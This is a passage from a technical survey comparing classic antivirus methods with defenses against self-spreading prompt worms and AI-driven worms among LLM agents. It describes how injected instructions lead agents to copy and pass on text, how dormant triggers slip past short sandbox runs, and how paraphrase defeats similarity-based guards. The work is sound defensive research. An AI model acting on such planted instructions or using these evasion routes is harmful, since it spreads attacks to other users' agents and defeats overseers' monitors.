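A monitor of this kind sees only the steps a program has taken so far and can stop it before the next one. It does not know what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the breach.

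"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block its next attempt to send a message. "Every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the seller might still provide the service, so the rule is never definitely broken.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The breach happens at a definite moment, but stopping the program cannot prevent it because time still passes. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a company's monitor might stop the company's agents from sending a message, but it could at best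 observe what outside agents do with a message they have received.

How a defender words a rule against copying therefore matters. "Do not change the startup file after reading an outside message" is a safety property, and it would cover the step by which the worm in *AgentWorm* survived a restart. "Do not pass on a message because the message told you to" is much harder to enforce, because it concerns the cause of an action. It resembles Schneider's example of information flow, where one has to know how the program would have behaved given different information, which a single run cannot show. This comparison is an interpretation, since Schneider was writing about ordinary programs.

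A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all messages after an agent has read outside text, but this would block a lot of legitimate work. Schneider also warns that a rule about sending has to cover every way the program can send. An agent might reach others by editing a shared document as well as by messaging them directly.

Cohen argued that detection by behavior is undecidable too. His example was a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets Cohen's definition of a virus, although it is doing what programmers want. Whether a particular compilation spreads a virus depends on the source code, so a defender who watches behavior still has to judge the code in advance.

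Amer and colleagues help reconcile this with Schneider's result. A monitor that sees every action and can stop it can perfectly enforce a rule that forbids certain actions. But if the rule forbids delivering harmful content, the monitor has to judge the content before delivery, and no monitor can do this perfectly when the kind of harm is undecidable. A monitor on the receiving side may still have a chance to stop the harmful action that follows.

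*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that use tools. A monitor can exactly enforce a daily limit on payments, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. But a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a judgment about meaning, which a model or other classifier will sometimes get wrong. Ray shows that the information available to the classifier sets the best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, so only more information can improve it. A ban on messages that cause their readers to copy them would require the same kind of fallible judgment.

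### From programs to agents

An AI-driven worm is a program, so Cohen's argument applies to it directly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) extends the argument to agents in general. For any method of predicting whether an agent will run a dangerous program, the paper constructs an agent that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what the method predicts. Restricting agents to approved tools does not solve the problem if one of the tools can run arbitrary code, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to that tool as data.

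Real agents have limited memory and running time, so the question is decidable if an algorithm can recognize the dangerous programs themselves. Franco and Gershenson show that it is still PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. But this is the worst case, and many real agents may be much easier to assess. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so a defender cannot rule out a worm by testing each agent alone.

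*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) goes further and argues that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action on arbitrary input is equivalent to the halting problem, and that nobody can therefore quantify the risk in advance. The second claim does not follow from the first. Undecidability rules out a method that is right for every input, but a defender can still test an agent on a sample of inputs and estimate how often it misbehaves.

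The theory applies less directly to prompt worms, because an agent may not do what the text it reads says. Amer and colleagues prove that no filter can be perfect for a recipient that carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that reading documents and being open to prompt injection are not enough to make an agent such a recipient. Franco and Gershenson are less cautious, and treat even a chatbot's influence on a human reader as mathematically analogous to an agent running a program.

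The evidence so far favors the more cautious view. In the *AgentWorm* tests, messages often failed to spread and became vaguer as agents rewrote them, so the agents were far from executing them exactly. An agent with a code-running tool comes closer because the tool executes programs exactly, but the agent still has to decide to use it.

### When the machine is a language model

Under Cohen's definition, a program can be a virus on some machines and not on others. Presumably a text can likewise be a prompt worm for only some LLM agents, since the "machine" would include the model, its instructions, its memory and its tools. This is an interpretation of the definition, not a theorem, but it is consistent with the *AgentWorm* tests, in which the worm succeeded about twice as often with some models as with others.

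*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-propagating ideas among LLM agents, describes an agent that refused to act on another agent's handoff message because it recognized the pattern. In the study, Claude Sonnet and stronger Claude models generally behaved as if their instructions always contained a warning against such ideas. A message that spreads through one group of agents may therefore fail to spread in another.

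Cohen's mathematical definition also requires the machine to make a copy every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may pass a text on once and ignore it the next time. A better criterion for prompt worms may be the average number of new infections each infected agent causes. By that criterion, the same text could be a worm in a large shared channel but not in a small one. If a text infects 10% of the agents that read it and each infected agent reaches five others, each causes 0.5 new infections on average and the text dies out. If each reaches 20, each causes two on average and the text can spread.

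A scanner that examines only the text lacks some of the information it needs. But defenders often know which models and settings their own agents use, so they can ask a narrower question, whether a text would spread among those agents. Whether it spreads may also depend on features of the text that are hard to vary. *Mind Viruses* reports that ideas without clear instructions to propagate tended to die out, although it does not rule out that more sophisticated ones could spread without them. If that holds more widely, a worm could change its wording freely but would still need to include some form of request to pass it on.

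In practice, missing information may be a greater obstacle than undecidability. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues informally that an attacker can support a request with a false claim that would justify it if true, such as a claim about who sent a message. An agent that cannot check the claim sees the same evidence whether the claim is true or false, and so would a detector with the same information. Any fixed rule must then either allow the attack or block the legitimate request. More computing power would not help, but a reliable way to verify the sender might. The paper acknowledges that the number of such indistinguishable cases depends on what the agent can verify.

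## Does running the suspect in an emulator or sandbox first still work?

Antivirus makers dealt with polymorphic viruses by running each suspect program in a simulated computer long enough for any virus to decrypt itself. Researchers now screen add-ons for LLM agents in a similar way, by letting an isolated agent use each add-on and recording what happens. In standard tests, the best of these systems catch most malicious add-ons and flag fewer than one in ten harmless ones. But researchers do not appear to have tested these systems on content that copies itself from agent to agent, which would be harder to catch for several reasons.

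### Generic decryption

A computer cannot run the encrypted body of a polymorphic virus, so the virus has to decrypt it first. A method called generic decryption takes advantage of this. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes a scanner with three parts: an emulator that imitates a processor, an ordinary signature scanner, and a control module that decides how long to continue. It works as follows:

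1. The scanner loads the suspect program into a simulated computer, where the program cannot touch any real files.
2. The emulator carries out the program's instructions, beginning where the program would normally start.
3. The scanner keeps track of which parts of the simulated memory the program changes. If the program is infected, these soon contain the decrypted body of the virus.
4. At intervals, the signature scanner searches the changed memory for known patterns.
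5. The control module ends the run when a signature matches or when the program has run for long enough.

This worked against viruses such as 1260, whose copies look different on disk but have the same body once decrypted. Because the method ends with an ordinary signature match, it raised few false alarms and could identify the exact strain. Nachenberg, who also wrote Symantec's 1996 white paper, reports that researchers could add detection of a new polymorphic virus to such a scanner in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

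The hardest part was deciding when to stop emulating a file, since most files are clean and never produce a match. According to Nachenberg, emulating every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but make the scanner too slow to use. Stopping after 15 instructions would miss viruses that begin with instructions that do nothing.

Symantec gives example rules for deciding how long to emulate a program. Each program starts with a 10% probability of infection, and emulation continues as long as the estimate stays above zero. An instruction that does nothing adds 0.5 percentage points. Overwriting a stored value before using it adds 1.2, since ordinary programs seldom do this. A request to the operating system subtracts 15, so emulation stops immediately for a clean program that makes one early on. Such rules were hard to maintain because a change meant to catch 5 new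 viruses might cause a set tuned to 500 others to miss 10 of them.

Generic decryption also failed when the virus did not decrypt itself during the test. Symantec anticipated viruses that would decrypt only half the time, or only after the user pressed a certain key. A virus written for the 80286 chip might also not decrypt itself on an emulated 80486, yet could still spread among older computers. Nachenberg considered emulating every program on 20 types of processor, but this would have made the scanner unusably slow. Other viruses could check for signs of an emulator and behave differently if they found any.

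### Detection without a constant body

Metamorphic viruses such as Simile have no constant body, so the signature scanner in step 4 has nothing to find. Evol, a metamorphic virus from 2000, changed even the fixed numbers in its code, and Ször and Ferrie report that search patterns based on those numbers matched nothing after the third generation.

The emulator was still useful, but for a different purpose. Ször and Ferrie describe running a metamorphic virus called ACG in an emulator and pausing whenever it made a request to the operating system. The instructions leading up to the request varied from copy to copy, but in one class of ACG viruses certain values in the request were always the same, so a scanner could recognize the virus by those values. The closest equivalent for an LLM agent would be the arguments of its tool calls.

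Simpler shortcuts tended to raise false alarms. For example, the Zmist virus often made one section of an infected file at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. Compressed programs can have the same feature, so a scanner that relied on it would flag some of them too.

Another approach was code normalization, which translates different versions of the same instructions into a standard form before comparing them. A program can increase a number by one by adding 1, subtracting −1, or using a special increment instruction. A normalizer turns all three into *x* = *x* + 1. In *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, Perriot proposed borrowing methods from compilers, which already simplify code to make it run faster. He argued that emulation took a lot of computation and was of limited use against metamorphic viruses.

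*Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) combined a limited form of normalization with a search based on what the code does. It described each malicious behavior as a template with blanks in place of specific memory addresses and registers (the processor's small storage slots). One template, for programs that unpack themselves, described a loop that reads data from one area of memory, transforms it and writes it to another, followed by a jump to the second area.

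Their tool looks for instructions that fit the template, then checks whether the right values pass between them. If the template sets a value *A* and uses it later, a matching program must use the same value at the corresponding point, whatever it does in between. The tool first runs quick checks, such as looking for instruction sequences on a list of those known to have no effect, and uses automated theorem provers for harder cases. Christodorescu and colleagues proved that the general matching problem is undecidable, so the tool handles only some kinds of disguise.

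They tested the tool on 21 email worms, seven from each of three families. Its disassembler, which turns a program back into readable instructions, failed on three worms, and the unpacking template matched all the others. McAfee's commercial scanner needed 13 signatures for the same set. The tool raised no false alarms on the programs it could disassemble from a set of 2,000 harmless ones.

The researchers then added irrelevant instructions to one of the worms, producing 20 variants of each of three types.

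| Instructions added | Caught by the templates | Caught by McAfee |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that do nothing | 100% | 75% |
| Operations on temporary storage | 100% | 25% |
| Arithmetic | 95% | 5% |

The tool missed only one variant, which replaced an instruction in the template with an equivalent sequence. The tests did not include complex metamorphic viruses such as Simile, which make many such replacements. The tool averaged 165 seconds per harmless program, or almost four days for 2,000 programs.

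Christodorescu and colleagues found the behavior by reading the code without running it, which is possible because each processor instruction has a fixed meaning. The instructions in a prompt worm are ordinary sentences, and their effect depends on the agent that reads them.

### An agent in place of the processor

A defender can test a message or add-on before use by giving it to an isolated agent and recording the agent's tool calls, network traffic and file changes. This sandbox is for testing, unlike the one that stopped *AgentWorm*, which permanently restricted agents while they worked.

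Most of the research concerns skills, a common type of add-on. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts for the agent to run. Skills are a sensible place to start because add-ons were the most successful route for *AgentWorm*.

An emulated processor does the same thing each time it runs the same program with the same input, but an agent may not. A message can still spread in a large channel if only 10% of the agents that read it pass it on, but a single sandbox run would miss it nine times out of ten. Five independent runs would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A defender would need 29 runs to reduce the chance of a miss below 5%, which would take about half an hour per message at one minute per run.

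Repeated scans of the same skill can give different verdicts. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) rescanned 89 skills with their company's own scanner, which reads each skill and also runs it in a sandbox. They got the same verdict 84% of the time. Most of the changes were for skills already close to the alarm threshold.

A text may affect some agents and not others, so the choice of test agent matters, just as the choice between emulating an 80286 and an 80486 does. A company can reduce this problem by testing with a copy of its own agent, but a public marketplace would have to choose among many kinds, much as Nachenberg's scanner would have had to emulate 20 processors.

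*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of skills for testing detectors, counts an agent's refusal as confirmation that a skill contains an attack. Its software runs skills with planted instructions and sorts the results by whether the agent followed the instructions, noticed and refused them, or behaved normally. Normal behavior is harder to interpret, because the instructions might still work on another agent or under other conditions.

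Generic decryption exposed a virus body that a scanner could compare with a known signature. A sandbox test of an agent instead produces a list of actions, such as reading a file and contacting a website, which may be harmful or part of the agent's job. A person or another model has to judge them, which brings back the false alarms that generic decryption had largely avoided.

### What a short test leaves out

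*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies to test only suspicious skills, shows how often a sandbox fails to trigger hidden behavior. The team selected 4,287 skills with suspicious patterns from a collection of 98,380. They ran each in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, using three to five requests and a time limit of 60 seconds. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

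The researchers also reviewed 413 of the candidates that the sandbox had not confirmed. Of these, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds, and 1.9%, or about eight skills, were attacks that needed several sessions. The rest were legitimate security tools. A dormant trigger is not necessarily malicious, so these figures don't measure the sandbox's recall, but they show how much a one-minute test can leave unexplored.

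Pandey and colleagues selected 6,309 skills without regard to whether they looked dangerous and ran all but three in a sandbox, mostly once each. About half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, which give broad control over a computer, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. Some skills also included a setup script that makes lasting changes to an agent's configuration, but the sandboxed agent never ran it because the skills' own files never mentioned it. A sandbox could therefore miss a prompt worm that depended on such a script.

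### Giving hidden behavior a chance to appear

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing trigger with *SkillSentry*. The system first reads the skill to identify what it might do beyond its stated purpose and under what conditions. It then builds a simulated environment that meets those conditions, for instance by adding a decoy file that the skill might steal or delete. An agent performs the same task four times, once with and once without the skill in each of two environments, one with the decoy and one without. The system reports a violation only if the skill caused a completed action that its stated purpose did not require.

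One skill was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed, and a scanner that read the skill accepted this claim. SkillSentry placed decoy files in the folder and ran the agent with and without the skill, giving no confirmation. The files disappeared only when the agent used the skill, and a second test gave the same result.

On two collections that mix harmful and harmless skills, SkillSentry caught about 95% to 96% of the harmful ones and flagged 2% to 4% of the harmless ones. It caught 99.5% on a third collection, which has only harmful skills.

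Running the skills without first reading them for clues was far less effective, catching only 2% to 8% of the harmful ones. Those percentages are consistent with samples of 25 to 50 harmful skills, so each may represent only one or two detections. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that an agent given ordinary tasks seldom triggers hidden behavior by chance.

Li and colleagues also tested harmful skills that had been rewritten with other researchers' methods to evade scanners. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a threat without a stable signature. SkillSentry caught between 76% and 100% of the harmful skills, depending on the rewriting method, and flagged between 0% and 18% of the harmless ones. Several scanners that only read the skills caught none of the harmful ones in some of these tests. The rewriting changed how a skill looked but not its harmful effect,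 which the sandbox could still observe.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, provide a more direct measure of what a sandbox adds. They gave the same group of language models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
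| Contents and sandbox records | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| Contents, sandbox records and matches with known suspicious patterns | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The sandbox records raised recall from 68% to 79% and had a larger effect on the false positive rate, which fell from 35% to 8%. Many harmless skills read passwords or contact websites as part of their work, and the records helped the models distinguish these from attacks. Cisco's Skill Scanner, which reads skills without running them, caught 68 malicious skills when it used a language model but also flagged 40 of the harmless ones. Its language model was much smaller than the one that made the final decision in the researchers' system, so the sandbox may not account for all of the difference.

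Truong-Le and colleagues had the sandboxed agent skip dangerous actions and record what it had skipped. The system gave most of these records less weight than actions it had observed. If the agent reported refusing to send a password, the system also checked whether the instruction to send it came from the skill. Each test lasted up to five minutes, and the researchers caution that one run without a malicious action does not show that a skill is safe.

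The false positive rates depend on the labels being correct. Two-thirds of the skills labeled harmless in the collection came from a public list that Truong-Le and colleagues had not checked for malicious content, so some of the apparent false alarms could have been real attacks.

### Screening for a worm

All five studies examine skills, not incoming messages, and none reports a test on self-propagating content. Liu and colleagues looked for six kinds of malicious behavior, including stealing passwords and manipulating the agent, but did not look for self-copying. Pandey and colleagues recorded "compromise spreading beyond its component" for 730 skills in the sandbox, but this means that an action affected something outside the component that took it, not that the skill copied itself.

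A worm may also take more than one test session to spread. In the *AgentWorm* trials, infected agents passed the text on only after a restart, so a sandbox test that ended with the first session could record only an agent saving text, which many agents do routinely.

The time and computation required are further obstacles to screening messages. SkillSentry took about two minutes per skill on one collection, and its models processed an average of about 188,000 tokens for each. That may be acceptable for a skill that a user installs once, but probably not for every message in a busy channel. A defender could test only suspicious messages, but would then depend on another detector to choose them.

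An AI-driven worm raises a different problem because it breaks into a machine without anyone approving an installation. A defender who captured a copy could still run it in a sandbox. But if that copy relied on a model elsewhere and the sandbox had no network connection, the test might show little more than an unanswered request to the model. The program that sends the request might still have a signature.

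A worm can keep spreading through the copies a sandbox misses. Ször and Ferrie recall that scanners in the 1990s missed up to 10% of the files infected by viruses that used a popular polymorphic engine. If users replaced only the detected files, the missed copies could continue to infect others until every file was infected and the scanner detected none of them. If a sandbox consistently failed to trigger certain versions of a prompt worm, those versions could likewise be the ones left to spread.

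## Can a defender block the act of spreading, whatever form it takes?

A sandbox can miss a worm that does nothing during the test. A defender can instead let a program run on the real machine and stop it when it tries to spread. By the early 2000s, researchers could stop a fast network worm this way in under a second, with few false alarms. Their methods relied on the worm's speed or its many failed connections, and a worm that uses an LLM to choose its targets may show neither. To stop prompt worms, researchers have looked for copied text, which misses some paraphrases. They have also restricted what agents may do after reading outside text, which interferes with ordinary work.

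### Programs that watch other programs

Antivirus makers call this approach behavior blocking. An early example was Bombsqad, a program by Andy Hopkins that stayed in memory while other programs ran. According to *Behavior Blocking*, an article from the 1990s, it stopped any attempt to write to a file or to a disk's boot sector, which a computer reads when it starts, and asked the user for permission. Bombsqad could not tell whether a virus or the user had caused the attempt, so it kept interrupting ordinary work until users stopped using it.

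Later blockers looked for a sequence of actions, as in this example from the article:

| What the program does | How the blocker judges it |
|---|---|
| Opens a .COM program file | Normal |
| Adds data to the end of the file | Suspicious, but allowed |
| Changes the start of the file to point to the added data | Typical of a virus, so the blocker stops and reverses it |

A polymorphic virus infects files in the same way as any other virus, so its changing code made no difference. In tests by Norman, a company that sold such a blocker, the 1993 version missed only 12 of 1,000 new viruses from 1994, while up-to-date scanners missed more than 20%. These figures don't measure false alarms.

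Several kinds of legitimate program behaved enough like viruses to set off even these blockers. Installers and updaters patched existing program files, and compilers overwrote old versions of a program with new ones. Some download tools created files and then filled them in bit by bit, and some disk tools redirected requests for the boot sector. A backup tool that restored old copies of programs would presumably have set off the blockers too. In their NIST guide, *A Guide to the Selection of Anti-Virus Tools and Techniques*, Polk and Bassham (1992) expected false alarms to be the greatest burden of such monitors. But the monitors needed few updates because they did not look for particular viruses.

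In an article from about 2002, a Symantec engineer described two ways to write the rules. In a policy-based blocker, an administrator lists the actions that programs may not take, such as changing system files. These rules are easy to understand but stop legitimate and malicious programs alike. In an expert-based blocker, specialists choose combinations of actions that are typical of malware. Suppose 80% of malware changes a computer's startup settings before it touches system files. A blocker could then protect the system files only from programs that had already changed those settings. It would interrupt fewer legitimate programs but miss malware that did things in a different order.

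The engineer wrote that behavior blocking had "a horrible reputation for false alarms". He still thought it promising, because malicious code's instructions can be rearranged in trillions of ways, but the code must eventually make a request to the operating system. By then, however, it is already running and may do damage before the blocker recognizes it.

Symantec later sold a behavior blocker called SONAR, first offered with its 2007 Norton products. SONAR weighed hundreds of attributes of each program, and some counted in the program's favor. For example, adding a desktop shortcut or an entry in Windows' list of installed programs suggested an ordinary installer. The 2012 version tracked more than 500 attributes and let analysts combine them into profiles. One profile described a program that had no visible window, tried to access the system folder, contacted an outside server, and had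 downloaded more than 15 files the day before. Any one of these might be harmless, but SONAR could stop a program that matched the whole profile. Trend Micro says its behavior blocker also judges combinations and sequences of events over time.

The engineer's argument applies to an AI-driven worm, which still needs the operating system to create files, start programs and open connections, whatever commands its model writes. It is less useful against a prompt worm, because the requests come from the victim's own assistant. When the assistant saves a note or sends a message, the operating system receives the same request whether the instruction came from the user or from a worm. A blocker for prompt worms would have to examine the agent's tool calls and track what the agent had read beforehand.

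### Slowing down new connections

A defender can watch only for signs of spreading instead of judging everything a program does. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) observes that an infected machine tries to reach as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an uninfected machine makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. The paper therefore proposes limiting how often a machine can connect to new addresses.

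Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five addresses that the machine has recently contacted. Connections to these addresses go through at once.
2. If the list has a free place, a new address takes it, and that connection also goes through at once.
3. If the list is full, requests to other addresses wait in a queue.
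4. Once a second, the throttle releases the oldest request in the queue, together with any others to the same address. That address replaces the oldest one on the list. If nothing is waiting and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest address to free a place.
5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

A worm that tries 20 new addresses per second adds 20 requests to the queue each second, and the throttle releases one. The queue therefore grows by 19 per second and should fill in about 5.3 seconds. In the test it took 5.4 seconds, and five connections got out. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after a single connection.

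Twycross and Williamson also ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulation of the throttle. The simulated throttle flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm and let most connections through without delay. They called these results preliminary and did not report how many machines the recordings covered. A false alarm would usually do little harm, since the throttle delays a connection before it blocks anything. Bombsqad interrupted the user in every uncertain case, but a user might not notice a one-second delay.

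The throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine, not from entering it, so it mainly protects other machines. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda into a network of 16 computers. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the computers did not slow it down. With throttles on three-quarters, it reached about half the computers in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. When every computer had a throttle, the worm could not spread at all. Throttling a quarter of the computers still cut the worm's traffic by about a quarter, and throttling half cut it by more than half.

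The throttle has little effect on a worm that contacts fewer than one new machine per second, because such a slow worm never fills the queue. Williamson later modeled whole outbreaks and found that throttling worked particularly well against fast-spreading viruses.

### Counting failed contacts

A worm that picks addresses at random will often try ones where no machine exists, or where the machine does not offer the service the worm targets. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) bases a detector on these failures. It can catch slow scanners as well as fast ones because it depends only on whether each first contact with a machine succeeds, not on timing.

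The detector compares two explanations for a host's behavior: that it is scanning for targets, and that it is normal. After each first contact, it updates a likelihood ratio:

ratio = (chance of these results from a scanner) / (chance of these results from a normal host)

Suppose that first contacts succeed 80% of the time for normal hosts and 20% of the time for scanners. A failure is then four times as likely if the host is a scanner, so each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. The ratio starts at 1. The detector raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 99 and classifies the host as normal if it falls to 1/99. Four failures in a row take the ratio to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, which triggers the alarm. Four successes in a row take it down to 1/256, so the detector classifies the host as normal.

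When some of a host's contacts succeed and others fail, the detector keeps counting until failures outnumber successes by four, or successes outnumber failures by four. For example, if a host fails twice, succeeds once and then fails three more times, the ratio goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the detector raises the alarm on the sixth contact. Jung and colleagues call the method a threshold random walk because the ratio moves up and down until it crosses a threshold.

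The figure of 99 is 0.99/0.01, because Jung and colleagues wanted to detect at least 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of normal hosts. A scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a normal host to produce any series of contacts that raises an alarm. The chance of flagging a normal host is therefore at most 1/99 of the chance of detecting a scanner, so it cannot exceed about 1.01%. This limit holds only if the assumed success rates are right and the outcome of one contact does not affect the next.

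The researchers tested the method on 24 hours of incoming traffic at each of two research laboratories, using the 80% and 20% success rates. They considered only outside hosts that had contacted at least four local machines, since the test needs four results to reach a decision.

| Laboratory | Normal hosts | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 2,811 | 33 | 1.2% |
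| International Computer Science Institute | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 33 false alarms, 29 involved web crawlers, which visit sites automatically to index them, or proxies, which pass on traffic from many users. Another three involved hosts responding to connections the laboratory had started, and one was probably an email sender with an out-of-date mailing list. Crawlers do scan sites, so whether to count them as false alarms is partly a policy choice.

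The true false positive rate may be higher than these figures suggest. The researchers did not know for certain which hosts were normal, so they labeled a host normal if it showed no other sign of malice and less than 80% of the machines it contacted had failed to respond. The detector also judges hosts by their failed contacts, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is "nearly circular". The method usually needed only four or five contacts to detect a scanner, while the laboratories' existing system waited for 20. But it missed 11 of the 83 web worms that the existing system had recognized by their signatures, because those worms had contacted too few machines for a decision.

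In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) combined improved versions of both this test and the limit on new connections to find infected machines inside a network. The method still depended on the worm scanning for its targets.

### A worm that takes days

Both methods would probably have found little to detect in the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built. Its copies together attacked machines only about nine times a day, whereas Williamson's throttle would let a single machine contact 86,400 new addresses in a day.

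The worm failed often, but mostly after it had found a real machine. The threshold random walk counts any accepted connection as a success, even if the attack that follows fails, so it would have counted these failed attacks as evidence that the attacking host was normal.

The worm also had to find machines before it could attack them, and that search might still cause a burst of connections or failures, depending on how much information the worm already had. An agent that can read the documents and settings on an infected machine may learn which other machines exist and have less need to guess. Failures are also weaker evidence of a worm in networks where machines and services come and go, because a normal user may try to reach a machine that was there yesterday. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) re-examines the test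 for such networks.

*Real-time detection of malicious network activity using stochastic models*, Jung's doctoral thesis, considers worms that know their targets. It proposes a test based on how quickly a machine contacts new destinations, whether or not the contacts succeed. But *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) aims this test at worms that try to spread quickly. A worm that makes few wrong guesses and takes hours over each target would largely avoid both this test and one based on failed contacts, even if its author had made no attempt to hide it.

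A defender can also restrict the steps that even a slow worm must take, such as entering a new machine. Guan and colleagues recommend "zero-trust" networks, which check the identity and permissions behind every access request, even one from inside the network. This would have made it harder for their worm to spread, but not impossible, since a request with a stolen password may pass the check.

A behavior blocker on the target machine could watch for the AI-driven worm's installation, but administrators also log in remotely, add access keys and install software, often with scripts that run on many machines. The worm would look unusual mainly because of who took these steps and when, which is hard to express in a fixed rule.

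Throttling has been proposed for messages too. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* (2004) used real contact lists to estimate how malware would spread, and found that a throttle would greatly reduce its effects. The messaging service could run the throttle on its server, so users would not have to install anything. But a prompt worm in a shared channel needs few messages, because a single post can reach every agent that reads the channel. In tests by Zha and Wang, one message from an account with no special permissions started a chain of three infected agents in each of three agent programs, and in a fourth test the chain crossed between programs. Each infected agent waited for its next scheduled task before passing the text on, so its messages came at their normal times.

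### Comparing what an agent reads with what it writes

Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tried to detect a prompt worm's copying directly. Their paper, *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented Morris II, a worm that targeted email assistants that look up old emails when drafting a reply. When an assistant retrieved an email containing the worm, it copied the worm's text into its reply, along with private information from other emails. The recipient's assistant stored the reply and could spread the worm further if it retrieved the reply later. The researchers ran all of this in simulation, using publicly available emails from the energy company Enron.

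They also built a guard called the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. Using a second language model to check each reply would have been slow and expensive, and a limit on the length of emails would have flagged long but harmless ones. Instead, the guard compares each draft reply with the emails that the assistant read while writing it. It uses three standard measures of similarity:

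- BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.
- METEOR matches individual words and gives credit for some variations.

For each measure, the guard keeps the highest similarity between the reply and any of the emails. A simple statistical model then combines the three numbers into one score. If the score is above a threshold, the guard prompts the user to review the reply before sending it.

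Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the guard on 10,000 replies, half of which contained the worm. With the threshold set to catch every worm in the test, the guard wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless replies. It also did well on worms with different goals or opening instructions. It did less well on a different collection of emails, Hillary Clinton's, where its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.97. The researchers had not tested it against attackers who adapted to it, and described it as a way to make attacks harder rather than prevent them.

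These worms were also easy to catch by comparing an assistant's output with its input, because Morris II told each assistant to reproduce its text word for word. The method depends on that copying. If an assistant reads "Please send the sales figures to Maria by Friday" and passes the sentence on unchanged, all nine words match in order. If it instead writes "Maria needs the sales numbers before the weekend", the longest series of words the two messages share in the same order is "the sales", yet a colleague would probably respond to both in the same way. The opposite problem arises when a user asks the assistant to quote the email, because all nine words match even though nothing is wrong.

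Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, measured both kinds of error with a later public version of the guard. Xiao passed a harmless instruction, to add seven to a ticket number, along a chain of three email agents, giving each agent a new number so that it could not copy the previous answer. Xiao counted the first agent's reply as spreading the instruction only if both later agents did the sum. This is a better test than looking for copied words because it records whether the text still had its effect.

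Xiao tried 72 versions of the instruction with each of two models. GPT-6.1 Sol never spread it, but GPT-6 Luna did in 19 cases, and the guard missed eight of them at its standard threshold. The guard gave one of the missed replies a score of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, although both later agents followed the instruction.

The same guard flagged 70 of Luna's 192 replies to legitimate requests, or 36%. Almost all of these false alarms came from tasks that involved copying:

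| What the user asked for | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgment | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 48 |
| Quotation | 37 of 48 |
| Reuse of a template | 31 of 48 |

The guard flagged every reply in which Luna correctly completed a quotation or template task. Xiao then chose a higher threshold that produced no false alarms on one set of legitimate requests and tried it on another set. The guard still flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies and now caught only one of the 19 that spread the instruction.

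Half of the legitimate tasks involved copying, so 36% does not estimate the false positive rate in ordinary email. The attacks were all versions of a single instruction, and each agent had to read the previous agent's reply, which a real assistant might never retrieve. Even so, the guard missed spreading replies and flagged legitimate ones for reasons that a better threshold cannot fix. When Xiao combined the results with those of an earlier round, the AUROC for telling spreading replies from legitimate ones was 0.53, little better than guessing.

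A better similarity measure might detect the paraphrase about Maria, but it would still not show whether the user had asked for the copy. Xiao illustrates this with 64 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same request, stored text and reply, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one and forbade it in the other. A guard that sees only the text must give both cases the same answer, so it is right exactly half the time. A guard that could also read the policy got every case right.

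### Blocking outside text that comes back

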